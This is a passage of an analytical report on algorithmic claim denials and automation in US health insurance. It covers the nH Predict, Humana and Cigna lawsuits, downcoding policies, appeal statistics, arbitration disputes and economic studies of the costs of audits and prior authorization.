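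The brief also says that coordinators use the forecast to help choose when to check whether a patient still qualifies for a nursing facility, although they make the final choice. The forecast could therefore affect when coverage ends, even if the doctor who decides whether the patient still qualifies never sees it. For example, a forecast of 16 days might lead to a check on day 16, after which a doctor decides that the patient no longer needs daily skilled care. If the forecast had been 25 days, the check might have come more than a week later.

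UnitedHealth wanted to begin with the question of whether nH Predict had replaced doctors in the named plaintiffs' cases, and to postpone wider disclosure. The court refused. In March 2026 the US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026) set out what the company had to produce:

| UnitedHealth must hand over | UnitedHealth may withhold |
|---|---|
| Documents on how nH Predict works, its goals, and whether its designers meant it to replace doctors' decisions | The data, rules, source code and medical guidelines behind it |
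| Policies and training for nursing facility claims since 2017 | The same documents for rehabilitation hospitals and long-term acute care hospitals |
| Savings it expected on care after hospital stays when it bought naviHealth | Its overall revenue and profits |
| Evaluation, pay and discipline records for staff who make recommendations about this care | Discipline records for all other naviHealth staff |
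| Names of staff who helped decide to end coverage for 300 patients | Names for every patient in the proposed class, which would cover thousands of staff |

These documents could show what UnitedHealth told its staff to do with the forecasts, and whether it rewarded them for following the software. But without the data and code, the plaintiffs will struggle to test how accurate the forecasts were, so the case could end without anyone establishing an error rate.

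The order also cites the Senate investigation, which found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay had more than doubled. The magistrate judge used the increase to explain why older documents were relevant and made no finding about its cause. The Senate's overall rate includes rehabilitation hospitals and long-term acute care hospitals, and the plaintiffs offered no evidence against UnitedHealth's statement that it doesn't use nH Predict for care in those hospitals. Some of the increase therefore probably had causes other than nH Predict.

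UnitedHealth later obtained more time to produce the documents. By August 2026, the two sides were arguing about money. The plaintiffs were seeking, among other things, the amount members overpaid for their insurance because of the alleged misconduct (*Plaintiffs' Response to Motion to Amend*, 2026). UnitedHealth wanted to add a "filed-rate" defence, which generally stops courts from second-guessing prices that a regulator has approved.

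Georgetown Law's litigation tracker, which lists filings up to 18 September 2026, shows no ruling on which side is right or on whether the suit can proceed as a class action on behalf of everyone in the same position. The plaintiffs are old and often ill, and some have died during the case. The caption of UnitedHealth Group's *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026) shows that estates or their representatives have replaced three people who were suing in their own names in February 2025.

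### Barrows v. Humana

A similar suit against Humana followed in December 2023. One of the first two plaintiffs was JoAnne Barrows, an 86-year-old who had been discharged from a hospital to a rehabilitation facility. The *Plaintiffs' First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024) accuses Humana of secretly using AI "in place of real doctors" to deny care. According to Fierce Healthcare, the plaintiffs also allege that employees faced discipline or dismissal if they did not keep to nH Predict's targets.

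McKnight's reported that Humana called the claims false and argued that the patients should have finished Medicare's four stages of appeal before suing. Humana also argued that federal law overrode the state claims. It noted in its *Defendant's Post-Argument Supplemental Brief in Support of Motion to Dismiss* (2025) that the plaintiffs had conceded this point for three of their claims.

In August 2025 Judge Rebecca Grady Jennings let the rest of the case continue. *AI Class Action Against Humana Gets Federal Judge's Go-Ahead* (Bloomberg Law, 2025) lists the surviving claims as fraud, unjust enrichment, breach of contract and breach of the duty to deal fairly. They concern Humana's alleged failure to tell members that it used AI for coverage decisions. According to *Judge* (Mealey's, 2025), Jennings reasoned that these claims were largely about whether the contract allowed the use of AI in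 reviewing insurance claims, and that the plaintiffs were not asking the court to decide what Medicare should cover.

The unjust enrichment claim survived in Kentucky, but Tunheim had dismissed the equivalent claim in Minnesota. He read it as a demand for medical payments that UnitedHealth owed its members, and ruling on that demand would have required a decision about Medicare coverage. Neither trial court has to follow the other, so insurers could face different claims in different states over the same use of nH Predict until a higher court settles the question.

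The fraud claim may also be harder for an insurer to answer than a contract claim. Proof that a doctor signed every denial would help Humana show that it kept a promise about who decides, but it would not fully answer the charge that Humana should have told members about the software. The case was still pending in January 2026, when *The High-Stakes Healthcare AI Battles To Watch In 2026* (Albarazi, 2026) listed it alongside the suits against UnitedHealth and Cigna.

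### Kisting-Leung v. Cigna

Suzanne Kisting-Leung and other members of Cigna-run health plans sued Cigna in July 2023, a few months after ProPublica's report on PxDx. They had coverage through employers, so the Medicare rules do not apply, and the main law in the case is ERISA, the federal law on workplace benefits. According to InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*, the plaintiffs allege that Cigna's policies promised a medical director would decide whether care was medically necessary, but that the directors were not really reviewing claims.

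Cigna called the ProPublica article misleading and said the suits that followed it misunderstood how PxDx works and when the company uses it. In its answer to the complaint, Cigna (2025) denied that its decisions had broken the law and that PxDx is an "algorithm". Whether PxDx is an algorithm probably matters less than the promise about medical directors, because Cigna could have broken that promise using a paper list.

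The judge dismissed part of the case in March 2025. All the plaintiffs lost their direct claims for unpaid benefits because they had not identified the plan terms that entitled them to payment, as Thomson Reuters' *Challenge to use of automated algorithm in benefit decisions allowed to proceed* explains. Three of the six, including Kisting-Leung, also lost their other claims. According to Courthouse News, Cigna argued that they had no standing to sue over PxDx because it had not evaluated their bills. The judge let the plaintiffs amend the complaint.

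The other three plaintiffs could continue with two claims, one that Cigna breached its fiduciary duty (the legal duty to manage the plan in its members' interests) and one under California's unfair competition law. These claims let them challenge how Cigna reviewed their bills, even though they had failed to show that their plans owed them specific payments.

The dismissal of half the named plaintiffs suggests that patients may have no way to tell from a denial letter which software, if any, the insurer used. A patient who suspects an algorithm may have to sue to find out, and then lose because the insurer's records show that a different process produced the denial. Insurers could remove much of this uncertainty by briefly stating on each denial how they reviewed the claim.

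### The "90 percent error rate"

Critics often say that nH Predict has an error rate of 90 percent, a number that comes from plaintiffs' allegations about appeals. The Lokken plaintiffs allege that patients win more than 90 percent of appeals against denied claims and more than 80 percent of appeals against refusals of prior authorization. The Barrows plaintiffs also allege a 90 percent success rate, and say that only about 0.2 percent of policyholders appeal, according to JD Supra. No court has tested these figures.

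Even if the 90 percent is accurate, it describes appeals. Suppose an insurer issues 1,000 denials, patients appeal 10 of them, and 9 appeals succeed. Assume for simplicity that appeals always reach the right answer. The total number of wrong denials then depends almost entirely on the 990 that nobody appealed:

| Share of unappealed denials that were wrong | Wrong denials in total | Share of all 1,000 denials |
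|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 0.9% |
| 13 percent | about 138 | 13.8% |
| Half | 504 | 50.4% |
| All | 999 | 99.9% |

The success rate on appeal is 90 percent in every row. With the appeal rate alleged in Barrows, the possible range is even wider, from 0.18 to 99.98 percent.

Actual appeal rates in Medicare Advantage are higher, at least for prior authorization. For every 1,000 requests denied in 2024, there were 115 appeals and about 93 full or partial reversals. The share of wrong denials could still be anywhere from 9.3 to 97.8 percent. These figures are also of little use for judging nH Predict, because UnitedHealth used it mainly for stays that had already begun.

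Marketplace plans, which people buy for themselves under the Affordable Care Act, present the same problem. UnitedHealth denied 19 percent of in-network claims on HealthCare.gov in 2024, according to Becker's Payer Issues' *UnitedHealth Group in the headlines*, but a shopper can't tell from that figure how many of the denials were mistaken.

The other allegations in Lokken make the 90 percent figure even harder to interpret. If UnitedHealth pays late-stage appeals to keep patients out of court, some reversals reflect its legal tactics rather than the merits of the case. If it keeps issuing new denials to patients who win, one patient can account for several reversals.

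Appeals can't measure the accuracy of nH Predict's forecasts either. An accurate forecast can still lead to a wrong denial, and appeals leave out all the patients whose care the insurer approved.

A random audit would narrow the range considerably. Independent doctors could review 400 denials drawn at random from all those an insurer issued, without knowing which ones patients had appealed. If they judged 52 wrong, or 13 percent, the true share of wrong denials would probably be between about 10 and 16 percent, assuming the doctors judged correctly.

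The 13 percent in the table comes from the federal audit of 2019 Medicare Advantage denials. It is a much better guide to wrong denials than the appeal figures, but UnitedHealth began using nH Predict only in July of that year. A new audit would also need nH Predict's forecasts, to check whether coverage ended close to the predicted day more often than the patients' recovery could explain. UnitedHealth has offered the Lokken plaintiffs a sample of records from the proposed class, which could support such an audit if the sample is random and includes charts and forecasts.

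### Employers who say insurers approve too much

In October 2026 six large employers sued UnitedHealth for the opposite reason, alleging that it routinely paid false, fraudulent and inflated claims with their money while collecting undisclosed fees, according to Emerson (2026), in *Kraft Heinz, Ralph Lauren among large employers suing UnitedHealth*. Kraft Heinz, Ralph Lauren, Whirlpool, W.W. Grainger, Aramark and Sterling Jewelers pay for their workers' care themselves and hired UnitedHealth to handle the claims. The employers' allegations are also unproven, and they would gain financially if a court accepted them.

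Kraft Heinz had made a similar complaint about Aetna in 2023, explicitly about automation. It accused Aetna of approving improper claims, including thousands of duplicates, through an automatic process with no human review, according to Bloomberg Law's *Kraft Panel Sues Aetna for Health Plan Missteps, Claims Data* (2023). In July 2025, a union health fund sued OptumRx, UnitedHealth's pharmacy business. The fund's rules excluded nearly all obesity treatment, but OptumRx allegedly approved more than 3,600 claims for weight-loss drugs, costing $4.3 million, Bloomberg Law's *OptumRx Weight-Loss Drug Claim Approvals Drive New Lawsuit* (2025) reported.

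An insurer could be too strict with Medicare Advantage members and too lax with employers' money, because it gains from denying a claim only when it would have to pay for the care itself. Suppose a $10,000 claim has a 10 percent chance of being improper, and a thorough check costs $50. On average, the check prevents $1,000 of improper spending. An insurer that pays for the care saves a net $950. If an employer pays for the care and gives the insurer a flat monthly fee, the employer saves the $1,000 and the insurer loses $50.

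The insurer may gain from a mistake. BenefitsPRO (2023) describes an allegation in the Aetna suit about "cross-plan offsetting". Suppose Aetna overpays a hospital by $1,000 from Kraft Heinz's money, and later owes the same hospital $3,000 for a patient whom Aetna insures itself. Aetna deducts the overpayment and sends only $2,000. The hospital has received the right total, but Aetna has saved $1,000 at Kraft Heinz's expense. Kraft Heinz alleges that the deduction most often benefited plans that Aetna insured.

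The Cigna case doesn't fit this account as well. Cigna runs some health plans for employers who pay for the care themselves, so it may have used PxDx to refuse bills that the employers would have paid. An insurer still has some reason to save these clients money, since they can hire a competitor. PxDx also lets doctors sign denials in batches, which makes each one very cheap. A flat fee discourages expensive checks but does little to discourage cheap automatic denials, so it may lead an insurer to both approve and deny claims too quickly.

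A direct test would compare how one insurer treats similar claims in the plans it insures and the plans it only administers, adjusting for differences in coverage. If the insurer checks claims less carefully when employers pay, it should approve duplicate claims and excluded drugs more often in those plans. Employers would need detailed claims data to run this test. Kraft Heinz says it asked Aetna for such data in 2021 and received an incomplete set that Aetna had selected.

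## How has each side responded to the other's automation?

Strictly speaking, in an arms race each side arms because the other has. Here, that would mean insurers tightened their checks because providers had bought coding AI, and providers bought more software because the checks got tighter. Both may instead have bought cheap software at about the same time for their own reasons, such as saving staff time. Restricting one side's tools would restrain the other only if the two are reacting to each other.

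The order of events doesn't settle it, since each side can point to an earlier move by the other:

| Date | Move |
|---|---|
| March 2021 | Aetna receives a consent order in Maryland over downcoding |
| 2022–2023 | Coded severity climbs at some hospitals, before most had AI tools |
| 2024–2025 | AI scribes spread through large health systems |
| Mid-2025 | Elevance and Centene complain to investors about providers' coding |
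| July 2025 | Cigna announces that it will downcode some high-level visits |
| October 2025 | Cigna's policy takes effect |
| January 2026 | HCA, a hospital chain, forecasts $400 million in savings from AI that year |
| March 2026 | Maryland orders Cigna to stop automatic downcoding |

Insurance executives have complained to investors about how providers code. *Payers Blame Aggressive Coding as the AI War Escalates* (Gale, 2025) quotes Elevance's finance chief on "more aggressive coding tactics" by some providers. Centene's chief executive, Sarah London, said similar coding was one reason members' recorded illness had increased. In September 2025, she added that in some places emergency patients with a fever "all of a sudden all have sepsis" (Roy and S K, Reuters). These executives were explaining disappointing results to shareholders, so they had an incentive to blame hospitals rather than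 say they had set premiums too low.

### Cigna's cuts to high-level visits

Cigna's R49 policy applies to office visits and consultations billed at level 4 or 5. It targets doctors who consistently bill these levels when the main diagnosis and other details on the claim suggest a simpler visit (Cantrell, 2025, *Cigna’s downcoding policy gets pushback from physician groups*). Cigna gives earache and sore throat as examples of such diagnoses. It pays for these visits at one level lower, and a doctor who disagrees has to send in the medical record.

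A claim for earache does not show how hard the visit was. The patient may also have had diabetes and depression, and the doctor may have spent most of the time on those. The American Medical Association (2025) asked Cigna to withdraw the policy because it conflicted with the coding guidelines.

Cigna first planned to apply its R49 downcoding policy to all doctors, according to *Cigna Clarifies Terms, Conditions of Its High-Level E/M Downcoding Policy* (Pierce, 2025). After protests, it told the Texas Medical Association that it would review only doctors whose claims over 12 months showed a pattern of higher coding than their peers'. It expected almost 99 percent of the clinicians in its network to be unaffected, and more than 97 percent of those who bill level 4 and 5 visits.

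A comparison with peers can catch a doctor who bills unusually high levels, but it does little about a general rise. If every doctor in a specialty gets a scribe and bills more level 4 visits, nobody stands out. But a doctor who has unusually ill patients and no scribe might stand out.

Doctors can ask Cigna for an exemption from its downcoding programme after it has downcoded five of their claims. Cigna then reviews the records for some of the claims it cut and grants the exemption if the doctor billed at least 80 percent of them correctly. This threshold is strange because a doctor stays in the programme even if the review finds that three out of four cuts were wrong.

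Appealing a single cut may cost a doctor more than it recovers. At Medicare's 2026 prices, a cut from level 4 to level 3 costs the doctor about $41. Premier, which sells purchasing and data services to hospitals, estimated that an appeal cost providers $57.23 on average in 2023 and that 70 percent of appealed denials were overturned, according to HFMA's *Battle of the Bots intensifies over denials* (2026). If those figures apply to office visits, an appeal brings in about $29 on average (70 percent of $41), or about half its cost. It would roughly break even if the insurer paid double Medicare's prices. The exemption makes appealing more worthwhile, since five appeals cost about $286 and a successful applicant recovers that after seven visits that Cigna would otherwise have cut.

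Cigna paused the policy in California after the state medical association asked regulators whether it was legal. It went ahead in Maryland, although the state regulator had told it two days before the start date that state law did not allow the practice. The Maryland Insurance Administration's *Consent Order* (2026) explains that an insurer in the state may pay a claim, refuse all or part of it with a reason, or ask for more information. Cigna had instead changed the code based on its own assessment and left the doctor to appeal.

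Cigna agreed to pay an $80,000 penalty and end the automatic payment cuts in Maryland. It also reprocessed every affected claim back to October 2025, a spokesperson for the Maryland Insurance Administration told Hille and Bazos (2026) for *Maryland orders Cigna to halt underpaying doctors or give cause*. In April the regulator reminded all insurers in *Bulletin 26-9* (2026) that they can still dispute a doctor's code but must request the record before cutting the payment. Cigna says it will continue limited reviews within Maryland law.

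Other insurers have similar policies. Oncology News Central's *A Real Insult* names Aetna and Anthem and criticizes the insurers for not disclosing their criteria. Dai and colleagues also cite Aetna Better Health, a Medicaid plan in Kentucky. But when Maryland investigated its five largest insurers in November 2025, it found downcoding only at Cigna, so the practice was less widespread than some doctors' groups suggest. Several insurers have paused, delayed or dropped such policies under pressure from doctors and state regulators, according to the Peterson Health Technology Institute's *Administrative AI* (2026), a report on a workshop with insurers, health systems and technology companies.

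### Software that predicts and appeals denials

Hospitals use their own tools to prevent denials and to appeal them. Prediction software looks for patterns in past denials so that staff can fix a claim before sending it, for example by adding a missing billing detail. If the insurer still refuses to pay, a language model can draft an appeal from the patient's record and the insurer's policy, which staff then edit. Staff at a Texas hospital system used Microsoft's Copilot to check the policy an insurer had cited and found that it was the previous year's.

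Nebraska Medicine told HFMA that AI had cut the time to write an appeal letter from 15 minutes to between eight and ten. The share of denials it overturned on appeal rose from 68–70 percent to "probably" 71–72 percent. For 1,000 appeals, that means about 150 hours of writing instead of 250, and about 25 more wins. The hospital saved a lot of labour but gained only a slight advantage over insurers, and something other than AI may explain the extra wins. Kaiser Permanente reports a larger gain, recovering about 15 percent more money.

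The saving can still increase the number of disputes by making it worthwhile for doctors to contest small cuts they used to accept. If the whole cost of an appeal fell by the same 40 percent, to about $34, contesting Cigna's cut would be profitable at prices above roughly 1.2 times Medicare's.

Few providers had deployed AI in billing and collections by 2025. In a survey by Experian, 14 percent of respondents had done so. Of those, 69 percent said that denials had fallen or that resubmitted claims were more successful. Experian sells claims software to providers, so it has an interest in the 69 percent figure being high.

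### Are insurers denying more?

Kodiak Solutions, which sells billing software and services to providers, found that insurers initially denied 11.65 percent of claims in the first eleven months of 2025, up from 11.41 percent in 2024. Denials over prior authorization rose from 1.46 to 1.56 percent. Both increases were small, although trade journals wrote about a "battle of the bots" that year.

Premier reported bigger changes, but for an earlier period. It put providers' spending on contested claims at more than $25 billion in 2023, up 23 percent in a year. It also found that denials of services the insurer had already approved doubled or tripled, depending on the insurer. Most hospitals had no AI appeal tools at that time, so the increase can't be a response to them.

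Final denials may be much rarer than initial ones. Cleveland Clinic's finance chief said insurers initially deny more than 15 percent of its claims, but less than 2 percent remain denied after appeals (Becker's, *Where payers stand in the 'AI arms race' with providers*). The appeals still take staff time, and the payments arrive late.

Denials have become faster, and some now arrive within seconds of the claim. This speed is weak evidence that insurers are using AI, because a simple list of rules can reject a claim just as quickly.

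Evidence on the volume of exchanges is mostly anecdotal. Several people at the Peterson Health Technology Institute workshop described "bot wars", in which each prior authorization request sets off more and more automated messages. One provider complained that "bots don't get tired of asking questions". The participants spoke anonymously, so nobody can check how common this is. According to the workshop report, only 40 percent of prior authorization transactions are automated, and most of the rest go by phone or fax.

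Denial rates also don't count downcoding. A Kaiser Permanente executive told HFMA that Kaiser probably sees more underpayments than denials, including hospital stays that insurers move to a lower-paying diagnosis-related group. These cuts don't set off Kaiser's usual alerts, so it has to search paid claims for them. If insurers are responding to higher codes mainly by paying less for them, the share of claims they downcode would measure that response better than denial rates do, but Kodiak's figures don't include it.

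### Arbitration of out-of-network bills

Providers can take some payment disputes to federal arbitration, which insurers do not control. Suppose a patient has surgery at a hospital in her insurer's network, but the anaesthetist is outside it. Under the No Surprises Act, in force since 2022, the anaesthetist can't send her a large surprise bill and has to settle the price with her insurer. If they can't agree, either side can start arbitration. Each proposes a price, and the arbitrator must choose one of them.

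The usual reference point is the qualifying payment amount, roughly the insurer's median price for the same service within its network. Suppose that is $1,000, the insurer offers $1,050 and the anaesthetist asks for $4,500. The arbitrator has to choose one of the two offers, so one who thinks the work is worth $3,000 should pick $4,500 because it is closer. Real offers are similar. Jones (2026) reports in *The Price Tag for the No Surprises Act*, a presentation for the Blue Cross Blue Shield Association, that in the second half of 2025 the median insurer offered slightly more than the reference amount, while providers asked for more than four times as much.

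Jones counts 2.2 million disputes concluded in 2025, excluding those arbitrators found ineligible, and estimates growth of about 50 percent a year since 2022. The association's member companies pay many of these awards, but the count comes from federal data. According to the O'Neill Institute's *California court issues first decision in insurer lawsuits*, providers started 99.9 percent of the disputes in the first half of 2025 and won 88 percent. That success rate gives providers a good reason to file more cases whether or not insurers use AI.

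A few organizations file a large share of the disputes. HaloMD, which specializes in arbitration for providers, started 22 percent of all disputes in the second quarter of 2025. At that rate it would file several hundred thousand a year, which would be very hard without extensive automation. But the counts do not show what software HaloMD uses, or whether any of it is AI.

Anthem, an Elevance company, sued HaloMD in California in July 2025, alleging that HaloMD and several providers had flooded the No Surprises Act dispute process with ineligible cases to overwhelm its staff. Becker's *California judge dismisses Elevance's No Surprises Act lawsuit against HaloMD* reports more than 1,500 filings over 20 months, about 47 percent of them ineligible. That is about 75 a month, which a small office could file by hand. The lawsuit is therefore poor evidence of automated filing, even if Anthem is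 right about the ineligible cases.

A judge dismissed the suit in April 2026 because Anthem could have raised its objections during the arbitration. A week later, a Florida court dismissed a similar case that Aetna had brought against Radiology Partners, a group of radiology practices. The Florida judge held that Aetna had adequately alleged fraud but had known about the conduct and failed to tell the arbitrators. Anthem has appealed. If the rulings stand, insurers will have to check each case's eligibility during arbitration, which gives them a reason to automate that work.

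### Reaction or separate adoption?

The best evidence of a reaction comes from cases where one side can name the cause. Rush, a health system in Chicago, built its bot for medical necessity disputes after one insurer sharply increased its denials and requests for records. HCA's finance chief said the chain was using AI because insurers were increasingly denying and underpaying its claims, according to Roy and S K. Among insurers, Cigna aimed R49 at the same two visit levels that scribes help doctors reach, and Elevance's chief executive told investors the company was "very aggressively addressing" higher coding.

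In a PwC survey, 70 percent of health plans ranked providers' AI among their top three cost drivers (Fierce Healthcare's *Healthcare costs poised to jump 9% in 2027*). That belief could lead insurers to respond even if they overestimate what the software does.

Both sides prefer to describe their use of AI as defensive, so their stated motives deserve some suspicion. A hospital billing executive told Gale that insurers were ahead on AI and "we're just catching up". A lobbyist for the insurer Regence told Oregon legislators that providers were adopting AI at much higher rates than insurers (The Lund Report's *Oregon health care providers decry use of AI to ‘downcode’ bills* (2026)).

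Spending figures do not show which side is ahead. Menlo Ventures, which invests in health technology companies, estimated that health systems spent about $1 billion on healthcare AI in 2025 and insurers only about $50 million. Yet UnitedHealth alone hopes to invest nearly $1.5 billion in AI in 2026. Menlo's estimate probably leaves out most of what insurers spend on building their own AI.

Much of the adoption can be explained without the other side's automation, because insurers would want the savings even if hospitals had never bought AI scribes. Aetna was downcoding by 2021, before AI scribes were common. UnitedHealth expects AI to save it nearly $1 billion in 2026, and its insurance business has spent its AI money mainly on customer service. In September 2026, Cigna announced a $3 billion productivity plan that combines automation with tougher management of suppliers (Pifer Parduhn, 2026,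 *Cigna unveils $3B productivity initiative, including use of AI*).

Health systems bought AI scribes largely to relieve burnout. The scribes may save little time, about two hours per doctor a year in one large study that the Peterson Health Technology Institute cites, but doctors report less exhaustion. Vendors turned towards billing partly because they were competing with each other. Dai and colleagues point out that the doctors' network Doximity now gives away a scribe, so other companies need something more to sell. In July 2025 the scribe company Ambience Healthcare appealed to billing departments by advertising that its product "drives revenue-cycle performance".

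On this evidence, insurers and providers bought the technology mostly for their own reasons and have since used some of it against each other. Downcoding and appeal software seem to be responses to the other side's automation, while scribes and general claims automation mostly do not.

Cigna's retreat from its R49 policy in Maryland and California could help show why providers buy appeal software. If they buy it because insurers cut their payments, doctors with many Cigna patients should have bought more of it in states where R49 stayed in force. If they buy it mainly to save labour, adoption should have grown at about the same rate in every state.

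### Companies that supply both sides

UnitedHealth is hard to place on either side because it is a large insurer that also employs many doctors, and its Optum subsidiary sells coding and billing software to hospitals. Optum also developed a "coding advisor" programme that monitors how providers bill. An Oregon psychologist told legislators that insurers use such programmes to find clinicians who bill certain codes unusually often and to warn them that their payments will fall unless they bill differently.

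UnitedHealth, which owns Optum, can gain from selling software to both hospitals and payers. Suppose Optum's software helps a hospital add $1,000 to a bill. UnitedHealth pays the extra amount if it insures the patient itself, but not if the patient's employer funds the plan or a rival insurer covers her. Optum can then sell that employer or rival a tool for checking the bill.

The American Academy of Family Physicians asked federal agencies in November 2025 to investigate downcoding, partly because some companies have both an insurer and medical practices. It warned that such a company could downcode competitors' bills while paying its own doctors in full, but did not show that any company had done this.

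Companies that work for both insurers and providers can also prevent disputes. Optum's pharmacy business piloted a system with Cleveland Clinic that automates prior authorization for drugs, and the company itself reported 88 percent fewer appeals and 68 percent fewer denials for missing information. The insurer Highmark is working with Abridge, whose scribe many hospitals already use, on a tool that would settle authorization during the visit. If a doctor orders 18 sessions of physical therapy and the guideline supports 12, such a tool could offer to approve 12 at once and list what the insurer needs to see for the other six.

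## Does automation on both sides raise or lower total cost?

Hospitals report how much money their software recovers and insurers report how much theirs saves, but these are often the same dollars. To tell whether automation on both sides raises total cost, one has to distinguish between the money that moves between provider and insurer, the work that goes into disputes, and the care that patients receive or go without.

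### One disputed payment, counted three ways

Suppose a hospital and an insurer dispute $1,000, and the hospital spends $60 on staff and software while the insurer spends $40. In the first two rows below, the hospital has already treated the patient and the two sides disagree about a code. The sums show the difference from a case in which the hospital never billed the extra $1,000. In the third row, the insurer refuses in advance to cover a $1,000 treatment that would have cost the hospital $700 to provide, and the patient goes without it. The sums in that row show the difference from a case in which the insurer approved the treatment at once.

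| Outcome | Insurer | Hospital | Patient | Everyone together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insurer pays for the code | −$1,040 | +$940 | No change in care | −$100 |
| Insurer refuses the code | −$40 | −$60 | No change in care | −$100 |
| Insurer refuses the treatment | +$960 | −$360 | Loses the benefit | +$600, minus the benefit |

In the first row, health spending rises by about $1,000, so the code can fairly be said to have made care more expensive. But the $1,000 goes to the hospital, and the country as a whole loses only $100 worth of work. In the second row, spending hardly changes, but the country loses the same $100 worth of work. The third row is a gain if the treatment was worth less than $600 to the patient and a loss if it was worth more.

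Somebody still has to pay the $1,000 in the first row, and who pays depends on the patient's coverage. A patient with traditional Medicare owes the same hospital deductible either way, so the money comes mostly from payroll taxes. A Medicare Advantage insurer loses the money at first, but may later offer its members fewer extra benefits. An employer that funds its own plan pays directly, while other employers pay through next year's premiums. Economists generally think workers eventually bear most of employers' costs through lower wages. A patient whose plan charges her 20 percent of the bill owes $200 of the $1,000.

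### Hospital audits

The best evidence on what such disputes cost predates generative AI. Shi (2023), in *Monitoring for Waste*, studied a Medicare programme in which private audit firms reviewed hospital stays and reclaimed payments for those they judged unnecessary. The firms earned a share of the payments they corrected, so they targeted suspicious claims. A simple comparison of audited and unaudited hospitals would therefore be misleading.

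Shi got around this by comparing hospitals on opposite sides of the borders between the firms' regions. When Medicare expanded the programme in 2011, some firms audited much more aggressively than others. The hospitals had followed similar trends until then, so a difference that appeared afterwards was probably due to the audits.

Admissions were 1.9 percent lower by 2012 where auditors checked one more stay in every hundred, and they remained lower even after the audits slowed down. Medicare saved $24 to $29 for each dollar it spent on the audit programme. The lower figure accounts for a settlement in which Medicare returned much of the money it had recovered. By that estimate, 89 percent of the savings came from stays that hospitals no longer billed, and 11 percent came from recovered payments.

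For every $1,000 that Medicare saved, hospitals spent $178 to $218 on compliance. Most of this came from a single jump in administrative costs in 2011, which suggests that hospitals were buying things like software and not just answering letters. Medicare itself spent about $34 to $42, so the two sides together spent roughly $210 to $260 for every $1,000 saved.

Whether that was worthwhile depends on how much of the $1,000 was unnecessary care. Shi used a second natural experiment to study the effects on patients. From 2013, auditors could not question a stay that crossed two midnights, counted from the patient's arrival. A patient who reached the emergency department at 1 a.m. was less likely to stay past two midnights than one who came at 11 p.m., so admitting the 1 a.m. patient carried a higher risk of an audit.

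After the rule began, hospitals became 0.7 percentage points less likely to admit patients who arrived after midnight. These patients were no more likely to return to a hospital within 30 days, which Shi takes as a sign that the lost admissions had little value, though return visits are a crude measure of health. Hospitals kept more of these patients for "observation", which Medicare pays for as outpatient care, and didn't send more of them home. For this group, part of the saving may have been money moving from hospitals to Medicare, with little change in treatment.

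### Prior authorization for drugs

*Rationing Medicine Through Bureaucracy* (Brot, Burn and colleagues, 2024) relied on something close to a randomized trial. Medicare assigns many low-income people to a drug plan at random if they don't choose one, and 91 percent of those in the study stayed in their assigned plan. The same drug might need prior authorization in one plan and not in another. Patients paid almost nothing for drugs in either plan, so price could not explain differences in use.

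Prior authorization cut the use of a restricted drug by 26.9 percent. About half of the patients who would otherwise have taken it got a related drug, and the other half got neither. Using a model of drug choice, Brot and colleagues estimated that banning prior authorization would raise drug spending by $96 per person a year and save about $10 in paperwork.

They took the cost of the paperwork from earlier surveys instead of observing it, at $18.53 per request for the provider and $3.95 for the insurer, or $22.48 in all. The inputs they describe seem to give about $7 per person instead of $10, but both are small compared with $96. At $200 per request, with 15 percent of requests refused, the restrictions still roughly broke even.

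The $96 does not include what patients lost. Brot and colleagues estimated how much patients would have been willing to pay for the drugs they did not get, based on how other people responded when their drugs became nearly free. The estimate was $56 per person a year if the restrictions stopped only the patients who valued the drugs least, and $207 if they stopped patients at random. The saving after paperwork was $86, so prior authorization looks worthwhile in the first case and harmful in the second. The estimates of health effects were too imprecise to show which case was closer to the truth.

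### Billing disputes and Medicaid

Disputes can also reduce care by driving doctors away. In *A Denial a Day Keeps the Doctor Away*, Dunn, Gottlieb and colleagues examined the messages that insurers sent back after more than 80 million doctor visits between 2013 and 2015. These messages record each denial and each new attempt to get paid.

| | Medicaid | Medicare | Private insurance |
|---|---|---|---|
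| Visits with at least one item denied at first | 24.2% | 6.7% | 4.1% |
| Average cost to the doctor of resubmitting | $14 | $10 | $17 |
| Share of the visit's value lost to billing problems | 17.6% | 4.7% | 2.4% |

Dunn and colleagues inferred the cost of resubmitting a denied claim from which claims doctors chose to resubmit. If doctors resubmit a denied $100 claim but give up on a similar $80 claim, and each has a 20 percent chance of success, resubmitting must cost them between $16 and $20.

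Doctors lost an average of $12.50 on a Medicaid visit. About $9.75 of that was money they never collected, and the remaining $2.75 or so was the cost of trying to collect. More than three-quarters of the loss was therefore a gain to Medicaid or its insurers, whose own processing costs the study did not count.

The study followed doctors who moved between states. A loss 10 percentage points higher made a doctor 0.8 percentage points less likely to accept Medicaid patients. Comparing clinics that the same medical group ran in different states gave an effect of about 1.5 points. These effects are modest, since about 80 percent of the doctors studied accepted Medicaid. But the typical difference in billing trouble between states affected whether doctors accepted Medicaid about as much as the typical difference in fees did.

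Dunn and colleagues calculate that Medicaid could cut its fees by 10 percent and its denials by 20 percent, keep the same number of doctors, and save $10 per visit. Their estimate excludes any fraud or wasteful care that the denials prevent. The current denials would be justified if they prevented more than $10 of fraud and waste per visit.

### What cheaper automation should change

AI can make paperwork cheaper, but in the drug study that saving is small. If software halved the cost of each prior authorization request, it would save about $5 per person a year. If it also made prior authorization a tenth less effective at limiting drug use, drug spending would rise by almost $10. The total depends more on how automation changes people's decisions than on how much clerical time it saves.

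Cheap requests would give insurers a reason to restrict more drugs. Brot and colleagues found that extending prior authorization to every drug would cost more than it saved, because so many patients would need paperwork for a drug they would get anyway. If a restriction on a drug with 100 users led five of them to stop taking it and saved $1,500, the 100 requests would cost about $2,250 at $22.48 each. At $5 each, they would cost $500, and the restriction would save money. If prior authorization then spread to ten times as many prescriptions while the cost per request fell by 80 percent, total paperwork costs would double.

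The insurer's incentive is even stronger because the provider does most of the work on each request. At the survey prices, the insurer bears less than a fifth of the cost.

Automation could also weaken prior authorization. A doctor who spends half an hour on a form shows that she thinks the drug matters, and one who doesn't think so may not bother. If software completes the form for every patient, the insurer can no longer learn this from a completed form. Brot and colleagues cite work on physical therapy suggesting that most of the benefit of prior authorization comes from the insurer's check rather than the hassle of the paperwork. In that case the savings could survive automated forms, as long as the software's answers are accurate.

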